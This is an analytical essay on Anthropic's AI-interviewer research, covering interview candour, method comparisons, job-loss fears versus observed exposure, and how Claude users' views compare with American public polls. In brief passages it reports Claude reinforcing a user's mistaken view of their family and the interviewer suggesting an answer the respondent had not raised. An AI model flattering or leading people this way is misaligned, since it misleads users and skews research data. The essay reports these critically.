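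People often say they feel at ease with an AI interviewer. In *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025), which included questions on personal finances, crime and violence, most respondents said they were at least as comfortable discussing such topics with an AI as with a human. In *Conversations at Scale* (Geiecke and Jaravel, 2025), an AI interviewed 422 French voters a week before the 2024 legislative election, and some of those who preferred the AI explained that it did not judge them. But people who feel comfortable can still give a flattering account of themselves.

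Better evidence comes from checking answers against what people do later. In one of the first studies to use an AI interviewer, Chopra and Haaland investigated why many people don't invest in the stock market. Geiecke and Jaravel report that the content of those interviews predicted the choices people made in a follow-up survey months later. The answers therefore contained real information, though on a subject that few people are ashamed to discuss.

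*AI Conversational Interviewing* (2024) compared AI and human interviewers in an online seminar, where students took part in both kinds of interview, in random order and with the same questionnaire. In a later, larger study with a similar title, *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026), Wuttke, Lang and colleagues conclude from the 2024 study and other small ones that AI interviewers perform about as well as student interviewers. But other students watched the seminar's AI interviews for technical problems, so those interviews can't show what people tell an AI in private.

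In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 41 university students to a text interview with either an AI or a trained but non-expert person. The interviewers asked about times the students had needed academic help, including a time they had not asked for it. Both groups used the same chat window and main questions, and the students knew which kind of interviewer they had.

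| | AI interviewer | Human interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Median length of interview | 28.9 minutes | 28.3 minutes |
| Average number of questions | 31 | 14 |
| Average characters per answer | 112 | 150 |
| Average characters per interview | 3,244 | 1,968 |
| Average specificity of answers (1 to 5) | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Students who skipped a question | 5 of 20 | 0 of 21 |

The AI could ask so many more questions because it wrote each one in about three seconds, while the human interviewers took 39. The differences in specificity and in the length of each answer could be due to chance, but the experiment had too few students to rule out a human advantage in specificity of up to about 0.7 points.

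The skipped questions are the most relevant result for candour. Guven and colleagues suggest that people may find it less socially awkward to decline a question when a machine asks it. The students may also have treated the AI interview more like a survey, or grown tired of its follow-ups. If awkwardness is the reason, an interviewer that can't judge people makes it easier for them to admit something embarrassing, but also easier to skip a question. Anthropic discarded about 29% of its interviews as unusable, though it had no human interviewers for comparison.

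Geiecke and Jaravel set a higher standard by using interviewers with PhD-level training. Eight PhD students in sociology then graded transcripts without knowing which kind of interviewer had produced each one. They compared each interview with what human experts could have achieved, with 3 standing for an average expert and 5 for the best:

| Type of interview | Grade compared with experts using text chat | Grade compared with experts meeting face to face |
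|---|---|---|
| Human, face to face | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| AI, by voice | 3.9 | 3.4 |
| AI, by text | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| Human, by text | 2.8 | 2.3 |

Each average comes from only 15 to 17 grades, so the AI's lead over humans in text interviews could easily be due to chance. Typing also seems to put human interviewers at a disadvantage, so text experiments probably make AI look better than it would against a skilled interviewer in the same room. Wuttke and colleagues cite research by Cuevas and colleagues in which AI interviewers got less rich answers than experts did.

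These comparisons show that an AI can conduct a reasonable short interview. They provide much less evidence about honesty, because none of the measures would reveal a false or incomplete answer. A student could describe one request for help in detail and leave out the time they cheated. The results also may not apply to Claude. Guven and colleagues used a small model run on their own equipment. Wuttke and colleagues tried GPT-5 shortly before the study, but it lost focus and asked too many follow-up questions, so they used GPT-4o.

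### Follow-up questions and plain text boxes

Geiecke and Jaravel also compared an AI interviewer with open text boxes, which are cheaper. They asked 466 Americans, chosen to resemble the population, what made their lives meaningful. Those randomly assigned to the AI interview wrote 142% more words than those who filled in text boxes, and trained sociologists thought the interviews gave a deeper understanding of people's views. Afterwards, 43% of those interviewed by the AI said they would choose an AI over a human for a similar interview.

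The AI could ask roughly 30 questions on the main topic alone, while the form had three boxes in total. People would probably have written more for the AI even if its questions hadn't depended on their answers. The experiment shows that a longer interview with follow-up questions elicits more from people than a short form, but not that the questions have to adapt to the answers.

Cuevas and colleagues tested adaptation more directly. As Geiecke and Jaravel describe the experiment, one interviewer adapted its follow-up questions and the other asked everyone the same ones. People were more satisfied with the adaptive interviewer, but their answers were not richer. This gives some support to the reader who doubted that Anthropic needed a conversation. Anthropic could have used a form to ask every respondent what their wish would make possible, and much of the material about family and free time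 might have appeared anyway. But a form could not have cleared up misunderstandings, as Anthropic's interviewer did.

In *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing*, an experiment with 1,800 people, chatbots that asked people to elaborate got more detailed and informative answers, but people enjoyed the survey slightly less. The chatbots also sorted answers into categories during the conversation, and assigned slightly too many because of *acquiescence bias*, people's tendency to agree with what someone suggests. The visual effects artist who said "Yeah" to an inaccurate summary in *Interview with Claude* may have shown the same tendency.

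Careful instructions can reduce this risk. Geiecke and Jaravel told their AI never to suggest possible answers, "not even a broad theme", and to ask only one question per message. Anthropic's interviewer broke both rules in *anthropic research subject #80,508*. After the developer said that tools requiring little input scared them, it asked them, in one message, to say more about the fear and what it would mean for their "work or identity" if being specific stopped mattering. The developer had not mentioned identity. They replied about the value of careful thought, so the suggestion did little harm, but a less articulate person might have adopted it.

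Longer answers are not necessarily more revealing. *Vocal vs. typed responses in AI-Moderated Interviews* (Valli, 2026) compared spoken and typed answers in 252 AI-run interviews. People who spoke used 236% more words, but their answers contained only 28% more themes. Both groups were similarly willing to open up, and 55% of participants preferred typing because it felt more comfortable and private. Anthropic's respondents could use dictation, but the conversation was in text, so the format may have helped with private subjects even though it made answers shorter.

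Typing also has drawbacks. Wuttke and colleagues randomly assigned 1,039 people in Germany to discuss migration with an AI by voice, by text or by whichever they preferred, and then gave them an ordinary survey on the subject. Only 571 remained in the main analysis, because the researchers could not match the interview to the survey for about a quarter of the original group and many others did not finish, especially people who had to speak.

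Those who finished rated the AI interview at least as highly as the survey on most measures, and a large majority thought it captured their views much better. But many, particularly those who had typed their answers, said they would prefer the ordinary survey next time. A typed interview can therefore be tiring even when satisfaction scores are high, as they were in Anthropic's trial.

In the German text interviews, answers became shorter after about the tenth exchange. The developer answered the question about fears seventh and the closing question eleventh, so in an interview like this, fatigue would be more likely to affect the closing answer than the answers about fears. Yet the developer told their most personal story in response to the closing question.

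### When the company asks its own customers

The interviewer introduced itself as "an AI interviewer from Anthropic", so respondents knew who was asking. This could have biased their answers in either direction. Satisfied customers may have wanted to be polite, while people who wanted a better product had a reason to complain, especially about things Anthropic could change. For example, some respondents found AI too restricted, and Anthropic decides what Claude refuses to do.

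Some people also treated the interviewer as the Claude they already knew. The respondent in South Korea who had lost a friend told it, "I should have talked with that friend, not you". Claude had reinforced one American respondent's mistaken view of their family, and that respondent said Claude should have been more critical. These people criticised Claude even though they knew Anthropic was asking, but their examples can't show how many others softened their answers.

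None of the experiments above varied the sponsor, so they can't show how much Anthropic's name affected the answers. A university could measure this by recruiting Claude users and conducting the same interview with the same model, telling a random half of them that the study was for the university and the other half that it was for Anthropic. For both descriptions to be true, the university would have to run a real study of its own and share only the second half's answers with Anthropic.

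The conflict of interest continues after the interview. Anthropic uses the interviews for customer research as well as social research, and it has a commercial reason to emphasise results that make Claude look valuable. The claim that people open up to AI is one example, because it makes Claude look like a listener people trust.

The most common reflection among Anthropic's researchers was that it was "viscerally moving to see Claude impacting people's lives for the better". Employees could easily feel this way about their product without distorting the analysis, but their reaction is a good reason to have outsiders check it. Anthropic did publish unflattering material, including the 18.9% for whom AI had not delivered and the stories of emotional dependence, but outsiders can't check whether it left out anything worse.

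### Does it count as qualitative research?

Anthropic calls its method "a new form of social science" and values it because it helps explain why people hold their views. Wuttke and colleagues' interviews about migration found differences in people's thinking that a survey scale alone would not have shown. Supporters of two German parties, the SPD and the FDP, were fairly close on an 11-point scale from easier to more restricted immigration, at 5.2 and about 6.5. But social cohesion made up 19% of what SPD supporters talked about and 9% of what FDP supporters talked about.

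Cotter and colleagues, the interview researchers who objected that Claude has no life history to reflect on, add that lacking one doesn't make it neutral, because AI models can reproduce stereotypes from their training data and the worldviews of the companies that build them. The researchers also point out that Anthropic did not disclose the instructions or hypotheses behind the follow-up questions, so readers can't judge how these influenced the answers.

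Fadi Najadat, a reader commenting on their article, agreed that AI can't fully replace human researchers but asked what to do when a study needs thousands of interviews in many countries and languages. This is the strongest argument for Anthropic's method, because without an AI interviewer the company would almost certainly have used a questionnaire rather than hired people to hold 80,000 conversations. Wuttke and colleagues present AI interviews as an addition to surveys and human interviews, and Guven and colleagues still recommend expert interviewers wherever researchers can afford them.

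Social scientists also disagree about what makes qualitative research good. Small and Calarco, who wrote a guide to evaluating it, asked colleagues how they would tell sound work from unsound. According to Geiecke and Jaravel, many admitted they didn't know. *What Makes a Good Response?* (2026), which cites Anthropic's trial as an example of AI interviewing, argues that such systems need validated measures of quality. It tests ten possible measures on 343 transcripts from 14 studies. Critics can't fairly fault Anthropic for not meeting a standard the field hasn't agreed on.

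Even so, Anthropic's study falls short on one of Small and Calarco's criteria, the time researchers spend with the people they study. Its researchers spent none, and Claude spent 10 to 15 minutes with each person. Most of the results are also counts of labels, so the study is closer to a very large survey with open-ended answers than to a traditional interview study. This supports Cotter and colleagues' distinction between qualitative data and qualitative inquiry.

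*The Census* argues that qualitative analysis requires deep reading and that nobody can read so many interviews. One person working full time, at five minutes per interview, would need more than three years to read them all, but could read a random sample of 1,000 in about two weeks. That would be enough to interpret whole conversations, including the dull ones, without relying on Claude to choose quotations.

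## April to June 2026: what the interviews showed about jobs and productivity

In April 2026, Maxim Massenkoff and Saffron Huang of Anthropic used the December interviews to study who feared losing their job to AI and who gained from it. Claude used what people happened to mention to infer their occupation and career stage, whether they felt AI threatened their job, and how it had changed their speed and productivity. Anthropic then compared the fears in each occupation with that occupation's *observed exposure*, a measure of how much of its work people already do with Claude.

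### How observed exposure works

Anthropic introduced the measure in an earlier report on the labour market. It starts from O\*NET, a US government database of the tasks in each occupation. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, give the exact rules. A task counts only if it appears at least 100 times in Claude's work-related traffic, and if ratings that GPT-4 produced in 2023 judged that AI could at least halve the time it takes. A task that passes both tests gets a weight between 0.5, if people mostly work on it together with Claude, and 1, if they hand it over completely. All other tasks get 0. The occupation's score is then an average over its tasks:

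observed exposure = sum of (share of working time × weight)

In an office job, 50% of the time might go to data entry that Claude does alone, 20% to reports that people write with Claude, and 30% to tasks that seldom appear in the traffic. The job's observed exposure would be 50% × 1 + 20% × 0.5 + 30% × 0 = 60%. Computer programmers had the highest score, 75%, followed by customer service representatives. About 30% of American workers, including cooks, lifeguards and bartenders, were in occupations that scored zero.

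An occupation can score low even if AI can do the work. As Mouchel and colleagues point out, lawyers who use a specialised legal product don't show up in Claude's traffic. The score also depends on who uses Claude. Yin and Ogut (2026) report in *Who Uses AI?* that computer and mathematical occupations produce 32% of consumer Claude conversations but make up 3.4% of American employment. They rebuilt the measure to test a published result based on it, that more exposed occupations have slower job growth in official forecasts. The link shrank by 45% when they reweighted the score to match the workforce.

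This is a bigger problem for forecasting job losses than for explaining why people fear them, because people in occupations with many Claude users have seen Claude do their kind of work, whether or not it will ever replace them.

### Who feared for their job

About a fifth of respondents said they worried about economic displacement, but that figure includes people who worried about jobs in general. For the comparison with exposure, Claude counted only those who said AI was already replacing or substantially reducing their own role, or was likely to do so soon.

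The share of people who saw AI as a threat to their jobs was 1.3 percentage points higher for every 10-point increase in observed exposure. People in the most exposed quarter mentioned this threat three times as often as those in the least exposed quarter. Software engineers, for example, worried more than primary school teachers.

For two occupations 50 points apart in exposure, the slope implies a difference of 5 × 1.3 = 6.5 percentage points in the share of people who mentioned a threat to their job. If 3% did in the less exposed occupation, about 9.5% would in the other, which is more than three times as many but still fewer than one in ten. The slope compares different occupations at one time, so it doesn't show how much fear would grow in one occupation if Claude took on more of its tasks.

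Early-career respondents were much more likely than senior ones to see a threat. The shares were about 8% and 4%, according to the newsletter Ninzaverse's reading of Anthropic's chart. Claude could infer career stage for only about half of respondents.

Anthropic concluded that people's intuitions match its usage data. Unemployment figures do not yet show the same pattern. In its labour market report, Anthropic found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed American workers since late 2022, using a method that could detect a rise of about one percentage point relative to unexposed workers. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Peter McCrory, an economist at Anthropic, had repeated the comparison with newer data and again found no relative worsening.

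Young workers have more reason for concern. In the same labour market report, Americans aged 22 to 25 started jobs in exposed occupations at a 14% lower rate after ChatGPT's release than in 2022, though the drop was barely statistically significant. Workers over 25 saw no such drop. Unemployment figures can miss a slowdown in hiring, because a graduate who can't find a first job may stay in education or take other work.

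### What people gained

Claude rated changes in productivity from 1 to 7, and the average was 5.1, which Anthropic describes as "substantially more productive". The scale had five levels for gains and only one for losses, because 1 meant less productive and 2 meant no change. A typical 5 went to someone who had finished about four hours' work in half the time.

About 42% of respondents did not clearly indicate whether AI had made them more productive, and only 3% described no change or a loss. If the average covers only those who gave an indication, and the rest had seen no change, the average for all respondents would be 3.8, which is still a gain on this scale but a much smaller one.

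Among people who mentioned effects on productivity, 48% said they could do things they couldn't do before, and 40% said they could work faster. One self-described non-technical person had become a "full stack developer", someone who builds all the parts of a web application. An accountant had built a tool that cut a two-hour task to 15 minutes. Fewer people mentioned better quality or lower cost.

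People in the highest- and lowest-paid occupations reported the largest productivity gains. Programmers alone did not account for the high earners' result. Some low-paid respondents, however, had gained in work outside their occupation. A delivery driver was using Claude to start an online shop, and a landscaper was building a music app. Their answers raise the average for their occupations but do not show that AI speeds up deliveries or landscaping. Among occupational groups, managers reported the largest gains, and scientists and lawyers the smallest, though most of the managers were entrepreneurs building a business with Claude.

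It was clear from only about a quarter of interviews who received the benefit. Most of those respondents said they did themselves, including 80% of senior professionals and 60% of early-career workers. The difference may be because senior people have more control over their workload, or because they are more often self-employed and keep what they earn. Another 10% said that employers or clients were asking for more work and getting it. One software developer complained that project managers had begun assigning increasingly hard tasks once AI arrived.

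### Why the slowest and the fastest both worried

Claude rated changes in speed separately, on a scale from 1 (much slower) to 7 (much faster), with 4 meaning no change. People whom AI had slowed down were more likely to see a threat to their job. Among everyone else, fear rose steadily with speed, so the chart is U-shaped. Ninzaverse noted that the "much faster" group was the most worried.

Among the users whom AI slowed down, some artists and writers found it too rigid to help with their own work but feared that its spread would make work harder to find. The slowdown may not have caused this fear, since an illustrator who finds AI useless can still lose a commission because a client finds it good enough.

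For workers with the largest speedups, Anthropic suggests that a job's future becomes less certain when the time its tasks take is shrinking quickly. Suppose five accountants each become five times faster. One of them could do all the work if the amount stays the same, but all five keep their jobs if lower prices bring in five times as many clients. The accountants can see how much faster they have become, but they can't tell which outcome to expect because they don't know how much demand will grow.

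Claude rated how much faster the interviewees had become, not how much they used AI, so the interviews can't support Ninzaverse's conclusion that the people who use AI most are the most worried about it. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) did measure use, in an independent survey reported in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*. They compared American workers in the same broad occupational group and with similar demographics, and found that for each extra ten hours a week workers used AI, they rated their own chance of losing a job to it 3.2 points higher.

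But the Boston Fed's *Workers’ Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* reports nearly the opposite of a U. The Boston Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, put its questions to a nationally representative panel of about 1,300 household heads in December 2025, the month of Anthropic's interviews. It asked workers who had some contact with AI whether the technology had made them feel more productive:

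| Response | Share of these workers | Estimated share worried about losing their job to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly disagreed | 47% | 6.4% |
| Neutral | 21% | 21.2% |
| Strongly agreed | 6% | 6.1% |

The most worried people were in the middle of the productivity range. The Boston Fed suggests that they were already using AI for some tasks but had gained little from it, while the most productive people felt secure because their employers benefited.

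The two results don't directly contradict each other, because the people and the questions differed. Workers who strongly disagreed had handed almost no tasks to AI, and such people are rare among Claude users. Feeling more productive is also different from working faster, since someone can finish each task sooner and still fall behind if they get more tasks. The low figure for the most productive comes from very few people. Even if all 1,300 household heads had been in the analysis, 6% would be 78 people, and 6.1% of those is about five. Still, the Boston Fed asked people directly about their fears and took account of their industry, age, education and income. Anthropic's U-shaped pattern could partly reflect occupation, with artists at one end and programmers at the other.

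### What Claude had to infer

Anthropic's results leave out people who never mentioned their work, who were probably not a random sample. Suppose 1,000 programmers and 1,000 cooks took part, and 50 in each group said AI threatened their job. If 90% of programmers mentioned their occupation, whether worried or not, Claude would count 900 programmers, 45 of them worried (5%). All 50 worried cooks would have mentioned their job, but perhaps only 20% of the other 950 did. Claude would then count 240 cooks, 50 of them worried (21%), so cooks would seem four times as likely as programmers to be worried, even though the true rates were equal.

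That error would hide a link between exposure and fear, but another could exaggerate it. A programmer who described using Claude at work was already talking about their job, while a cook who described planning a holiday with it might have feared for theirs just as much and never mentioned it. The transcripts don't show which error was larger.

Anthropic also ran a separate analysis of only the roughly 11% of respondents who had stated their occupation outright. This guards against wrong guesses by Claude about people's jobs, but it still leaves out those who said nothing about their work.

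The U-shape has the same weakness as the link between worry about jobs and negative views of AI, since each person's two ratings came from the same transcript. Someone who said that AI now does a week's work in an hour and that they will soon be redundant could raise both ratings with that one remark. The link with exposure is less vulnerable to this problem because the exposure scores came from Claude's traffic, not the interviews.

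The interviews covered only personal accounts, so they left out people who use Claude only through an employer, who are the most likely to see the gains go to that employer. Anthropic acknowledges that its respondents may have been more likely to see the benefits as their own. The 60% and 80% who named themselves as beneficiaries are therefore poor estimates for workers in general, though the gap between the two figures could still be real.

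### Asking directly: the Economic Index Survey

Massenkoff and Huang wrote that surveys with direct questions should confirm their findings. On the day they published, Anthropic (2026) launched one, the Anthropic Economic Index Survey. Each month it invites a small random sample of Claude users whose personal accounts are at least two weeks old. Anthropic Interviewer asks them about changes in their work, what they expect over the next year, and what they hope an economy shaped by AI will look like in ten years.

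Random invitations keep out people who follow a link because they are already interested in Anthropic's research, but those invited can still decline. For the first results, in June, Anthropic also dropped people with fewer than five recent sessions because it wanted to compare respondents' answers with their usage. About 30% of the remaining 9,700 respondents worked in computing and mathematics, and only 12% were women.

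Respondents estimated what share of their work tasks AI could do entirely on its own. According to The Decoder's *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work*, about 33% said 30% to 60% of their tasks, 14% said 60% to 90%, and 4% said nearly all. The headline overstates this, because someone in the 30% to 60% group may have meant only a third of their tasks. The share who thought AI could do at least half is between 18% and 51%.

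People in occupations with higher observed exposure reported that AI could do more of their work. This supports Anthropic's view that they know where AI is already capable, but it does not show that they are more afraid. Hartley and colleagues provide better evidence of that fear, because they asked about it directly and measured exposure without relying on Claude's traffic. Workers in more exposed occupations put their chance of losing their job to AI within two years at 21% on average, compared with 16% for the rest. The link between exposure and fear in the April analysis is therefore probably real, although its 1.3-point slope remains untested.

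The survey also supports the finding about career stage. Early-career workers were the most concerned about losing their jobs and gave the highest estimates of how much of their work AI could do. People with at least 15 years of experience put that share about 10 percentage points lower than those in their first year. These experienced workers often said that AI lacked judgement and could not build trust or manage people. More than a third of all respondents put a junior colleague's chance of losing their job within a year above 60%.

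Fewer people feared for their own jobs. About 10% thought they were likely or very likely to lose their job within a year for any reason, and 38% of those, or about 4% of all respondents, gave AI as a reason. That 4% is close to the low shares that the April slope implies for single occupations, even though the interviews recorded only what people volunteered.

When Anthropic asked about each kind of gain, 86% reported more speed, 82% wider scope and 69% better quality, so the ranking of scope above speed did not hold up. Most users seem to get both. In the interviews, people may have talked more about new abilities because these make a better story than finishing sooner.

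The fast end of the U is harder to judge, because respondents who delegated whole tasks to Claude most often were more optimistic than others about AI's effect on their pay, job security and chances of finding a new job. If seeing AI do their work were enough to make people afraid, these respondents should have been among the most worried. Their optimism may arise because enthusiasts delegate more, although the result barely changed when Anthropic controlled for how long each person had used Claude.

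People can also delegate tasks to AI without becoming much faster at their main job. Hartley and colleagues found that workers with above-average fear were more likely to use AI for programming, mathematics and technology design. Nearly half of the less fearful workers used it for writing, compared with about a third of the more fearful. A worker may find the job more pleasant when AI handles emails but feel less secure if it takes over the skill the employer pays for.

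## June to October 2026: how the answers compare with those of the general public

Anthropic's interviews and its monthly survey about work reached only Claude users. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) published the first results of the Anthropic Public Record, a series of surveys of the American public, including people who never use AI. Roughly 1,000 Americans had voted on rules for Anthropic's chatbot in 2023, but Anthropic described the Public Record as the first time it had spoken to the general public.

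The polling company YouGov surveyed 51,993 people aged 16 and over from its online panel between 1 November and 11 December 2025. The Claude interviews began on 4 December, so changes in the news are unlikely to explain much of the difference between the two sets of answers. The survey design had 52 separate samples, one for each state, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico, most with a target of about 1,000 people. Weighting matched the combined sample to the census on state, age, gender, education and race or ethnicity. A Californian's answer counts for more than an Iowan's because a similar number of respondents represents a much larger population in California.

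Weighting makes the sample more representative but less precise. The national margin of error is 0.6 percentage points, about what a simple random sample of 27,000 would give. The survey leaves out people who are not online, and panel members may differ from other Americans in ways that weighting can't correct. But the panel members had signed up to answer surveys in general, whereas the interviewees had chosen to talk to Claude about AI.

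### The two sets of results

| | Claude users | American public |
|---|---|---|
| How people gave their hopes | One main wish, in their own words | Top three from a list of 17 |
| Leading hope | Professional excellence, 18.8% | Curing diseases, 48% |
| How people gave their fears | Any number, in their own words | Ratings of 20 listed harms |
| Leading fear | Unreliability, 26.7% | Job loss, 64% |
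| Worried about jobs | 22.3% | 64% |
| Worried about losing the ability to think | 16.3% | 56% |
| Worried about misinformation | 13.6% | 52% |

The public's second most common hope was helping people with disabilities, at 36%, and technological progress and making life easier tied for third at 23%. If everyone had picked three hopes at random, each hope would have received about 18%, so 48% for curing diseases reflects a strong preference.

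Among Claude users, curing disease falls under the category "societal transformation", which was the main vision of 9.4%. That share leaves out anyone who also hopes for a cure but named a more personal wish, so it can't be compared directly with the 48%.

People's hopes for AI are also a poor guide to how they use it. Therapy and reducing loneliness ranked lowest among the public's 17 hopes. Yet in Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 adults, 10% said they used chatbots for emotional support or advice, which is about one in five chatbot users.

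The two groups probably do differ in what they want from AI at work, since someone who wants no AI in their job has little reason to open a Claude account. YouGov asked Americans about 14 workplace tasks, and for most of the tasks a majority did not want AI involved in their own job. Even for research and data analysis, where they rated AI highest, nearly half wanted no AI involved. The most common vision among Claude users was for AI to take over the routine part of their work.

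Some fears ranked in the same order in both studies. More Americans worried about criminal use than about AI "going rogue", and Claude users raised malicious use about twice as often as existential risk. The studies asked very different questions, so neither question alone is likely to explain the shared order. Unreliability is harder to compare because Anthropic's announcement names only some of the 20 harms, and unreliability is not among them, so the public may not have been able to choose it.

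### Why 64% minus 22.3% means nothing

In the survey, people flagged each listed harm that concerned them and rated their worry on a five-point scale. Anthropic counted anyone who chose "somewhat worried", the second point, or higher. In the interviews, people had to think of a worry themselves and type it out.

A list reminds people of worries they would not have thought to mention, and ticking a box takes little effort. For each of the 20 harms on the list, at least a quarter of Americans had some worry. Given the three published shares above 50%, the average American was worried about at least six of the harms. Claude users voiced an average of 2.3 concerns.

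If 64 out of 100 people worry that AI will take jobs, a pollster who asks them to choose their worries from a list would count all 64. An interviewer who asks the same people an open question would count only those who think of jobs at that moment, perhaps 22. The other 42 are also worried but didn't mention it, so the gap of 42 percentage points between the two results doesn't reflect a difference in opinion.

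The share who mention a worry depends on two things:

share who mention it = share who have it × chance that a worried person mentions it

The interviews give only the first of these three numbers, 22.3% for jobs. If 35% of worried Claude users mentioned jobs, then 64% of all users were worried, the same as the public. The share of users who were worried would be 54% if 41% of them mentioned jobs, and 74% if 30% did. So Claude users could be less or more worried than the public, and the interviews alone aren't enough to tell which.

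The 22.3% figure also covers users worldwide. North American users are a better match for an American survey, but their figure is 24.6%, which narrows the gap only from 42 points to 39.

The wording of a closed question matters too. Rainie and Anderson (2026), in *Human Purpose in Peril*, report a May poll by Elon University that asked Americans to choose between two statements, with no middle option. In that poll, 64% said AI would undermine people's sense of purpose, and 36% said it would free them to find greater purpose. Among Claude users, 11.7% raised the loss of meaning or creativity.

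Anthropic warns that even its own questions about hopes and fears can't be compared with each other, because people could choose only three hopes but any number of fears. Americans therefore aren't necessarily more fearful than hopeful just because 64% chose job loss as a fear and 48% chose curing diseases as a hope.

### Which way a sample of users leans

The survey, unlike the interviews, included non-users, who answered the same question as users. Job loss worried 54% of people who use AI at work every day and 70% of people who don't use AI. A sample of only users therefore probably understates how much the public worries about jobs.

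These figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the 39-point gap comes from the sample. If Claude users resemble people who use AI daily at work, about 54% of them would have reported this worry when shown the list, 10 points below the public. The sample would then explain about a quarter of the gap. The other 29 points, from 54% down to the 24.6% in the North American interviews, would come from the way Anthropic asked the question.

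The estimate also gives an idea of what the public might have said in an interview. If worried people were equally likely to mention jobs whether or not they used AI, the North American figure would rise from 24.6% to about 29% (24.6% × 64 / 54). The same correction would raise the worldwide figure from 22.3% to 26.4%, almost level with unreliability at 26.7%. People who don't use AI also encounter fewer of its mistakes, so unreliability may have come first in the interviews only because everyone interviewed was a user.

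The correction is crude because the American ratio may not hold in other countries, and many Claude users don't use AI at work every day. Others are keener on AI than the average daily user, and people who volunteer to discuss it with an AI company may well be among them. In February 2026, 6% of American adults told Pew Research Center that they ever used Claude, compared with 44% for ChatGPT.

A survey of only heavy AI users would have understated the public's fears about AI but closely matched its support for government involvement. Anthropic looked separately at the 6% of Americans who used AI every day both for work and in their personal lives. They were less worried than the public about every harm on the list, but 74% wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI, compared with 71% of all Americans.

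### Why this does not show that using AI reduces worry

Anthropic suggests that people who use AI may learn to work with it instead of being replaced by it, or may come to see its limits. Either could be true, but YouGov questioned each person only once, and the same figures could arise if nobody had changed their mind.

Suppose 512 out of 800 people (64%) worry about job loss, and worried people are less inclined to try AI. If 162 of the 512 start using it, along with 138 of the 288 who aren't worried, there will be 300 users and 500 non-users. Of the users, 162 (54%) are worried, compared with 350 (70%) of the non-users. These percentages match the survey's, even though using AI didn't change whether anyone worried.

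The heaviest users seem to have been different to begin with. Nearly two-thirds of the 6% called themselves early adopters of new technology, compared with 30% of the public. Anthropic thinks their lower level of worry probably reflects this outlook. That weakens its suggestion that the same people may show where mainstream opinion is heading, because someone who starts using AI at their employer's insistence won't acquire an early adopter's outlook by doing so.

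Education does not explain the gap between users and non-users. Worry about job loss rose with education and was almost 10 percentage points more common among people with postgraduate degrees than among those who had gone no further than high school. The heaviest users were more likely than average to have been to college, which should have made them more worried. The gap might therefore be wider among people with the same education.

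Americans have become more pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs even as more of them use it. The share of American adults who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in early 2026, according to Pew Research Center. Over roughly the same period, the share who expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% to 71%, and only 5% expected more jobs. The job figures come from another Pew survey of 3,488 adults, reported in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026).

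Adults under 30 use AI more than older adults, but the share of them who were more concerned than excited about it rose from 39% to 55% in those two years. Anthropic also found more fear for their own jobs among Claude users who were early in their careers. Experience with AI could still have reassured some people while news about layoffs worried everyone. But these findings make it unlikely that wider use alone will lead the public to share the views of today's users.

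The Pew surveys are also a useful check on Anthropic's 64%, since Anthropic had no part in them. Pew used a closed question, and expecting fewer jobs is not quite the same as worrying about it, but a large majority of Americans expressed a gloomy view of AI and jobs in both Pew's and Anthropic's surveys. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026), published by Axios in October, reported on an index in which people also expected AI to grow the economy but not employment. Overall sentiment about AI was 42 out of 100, based on more than 7,300 adults.

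Researchers could test whether using AI reduces worry by giving a random half of a group of non-users free access to it for some months and questioning both halves before and after. Anthropic plans to repeat the Public Record, which will show whether national opinion changes. It would need to question the same people again to show whether those who take up AI become less worried.

### Is dependence on AI still mostly a fear?

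The public's second most common fear was cognitive dependency, meaning that people become unable to think for themselves. As with jobs, people who use AI at work every day were less likely to worry about this (46%) than people who never use it at work (62%). Educators were the second most worried occupational group, after people in arts and design. This fits the interviews, where teachers were the most likely to have seen cognitive atrophy.

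Anthropic also asked how much disruption people would feel if AI became unavailable the next day. About a quarter of Americans expected significant disruption, and more than half of that group were not worried about dependency. The share expecting significant disruption was about a fifth among people who worried about dependency and about a third among those who did not. Anthropic concluded that the fear of dependency is mostly about the future.

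But disruption is a poor measure of whether someone has lost the ability to think. A programmer whose tools vanished overnight would lose a day's work even if their skills were intact. A student could manage a day without AI and still have stopped learning to write. A teacher might worry because of what has happened to her students, yet not use AI at all. In the interviews, about half of those who raised cognitive atrophy had already seen it in themselves or others.

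People report more signs of dependence when asked about it more directly. In the Elon University poll, 39% of people who used AI language models said they were growing overly dependent on them for answers instead of thinking for themselves, and 51% felt at least some of the time that they were being lazy or taking shortcuts. Rainie and Anderson also found that 65% of adults had used such a model in the past week, far more than the 49% who had told Pew three months earlier that they ever used chatbots. That jump is too large for three months, so the two polls probably reached different people or defined use differently. The 39% therefore suggests that the feeling is common, but the figure is imprecise.

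### Who the public trusts to decide

Only 15% of Americans trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest share for any institution in the survey. By comparison, 20% trusted the federal government and 43% trusted independent experts. Similarly, Pew found that 59% of adults had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly.

In Anthropic's survey, 71% wanted the government involved, but 67% in Pew's had little or no confidence that it would regulate AI effectively. When Anthropic asked what would best ensure that AI benefits humanity, 47% put legal liability for AI companies in their top three, more than any other option. Putting safety ahead of growth came second at 44%, and 27% chose slowing development.

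The 15% matters here because an AI company conducted the interviews. People who distrust AI companies have a good reason to decline an interview with one, and the heaviest users in the survey trusted these companies more than the public did. The people who talked to Anthropic Interviewer were therefore probably more trusting of AI companies than Americans in general, and perhaps more likely to believe that Anthropic would act on what they said.

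### How far Anthropic's staff differ from the public

In October 2026, Anthropic published another comparison, this time between the public and its own employees. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of staff and 39% of American adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Both groups answered mostly the same closed questions, so the 52-point gap mainly reflects a difference between the groups rather than in what they were asked. The interview results can't be subtracted from the public's in this way.

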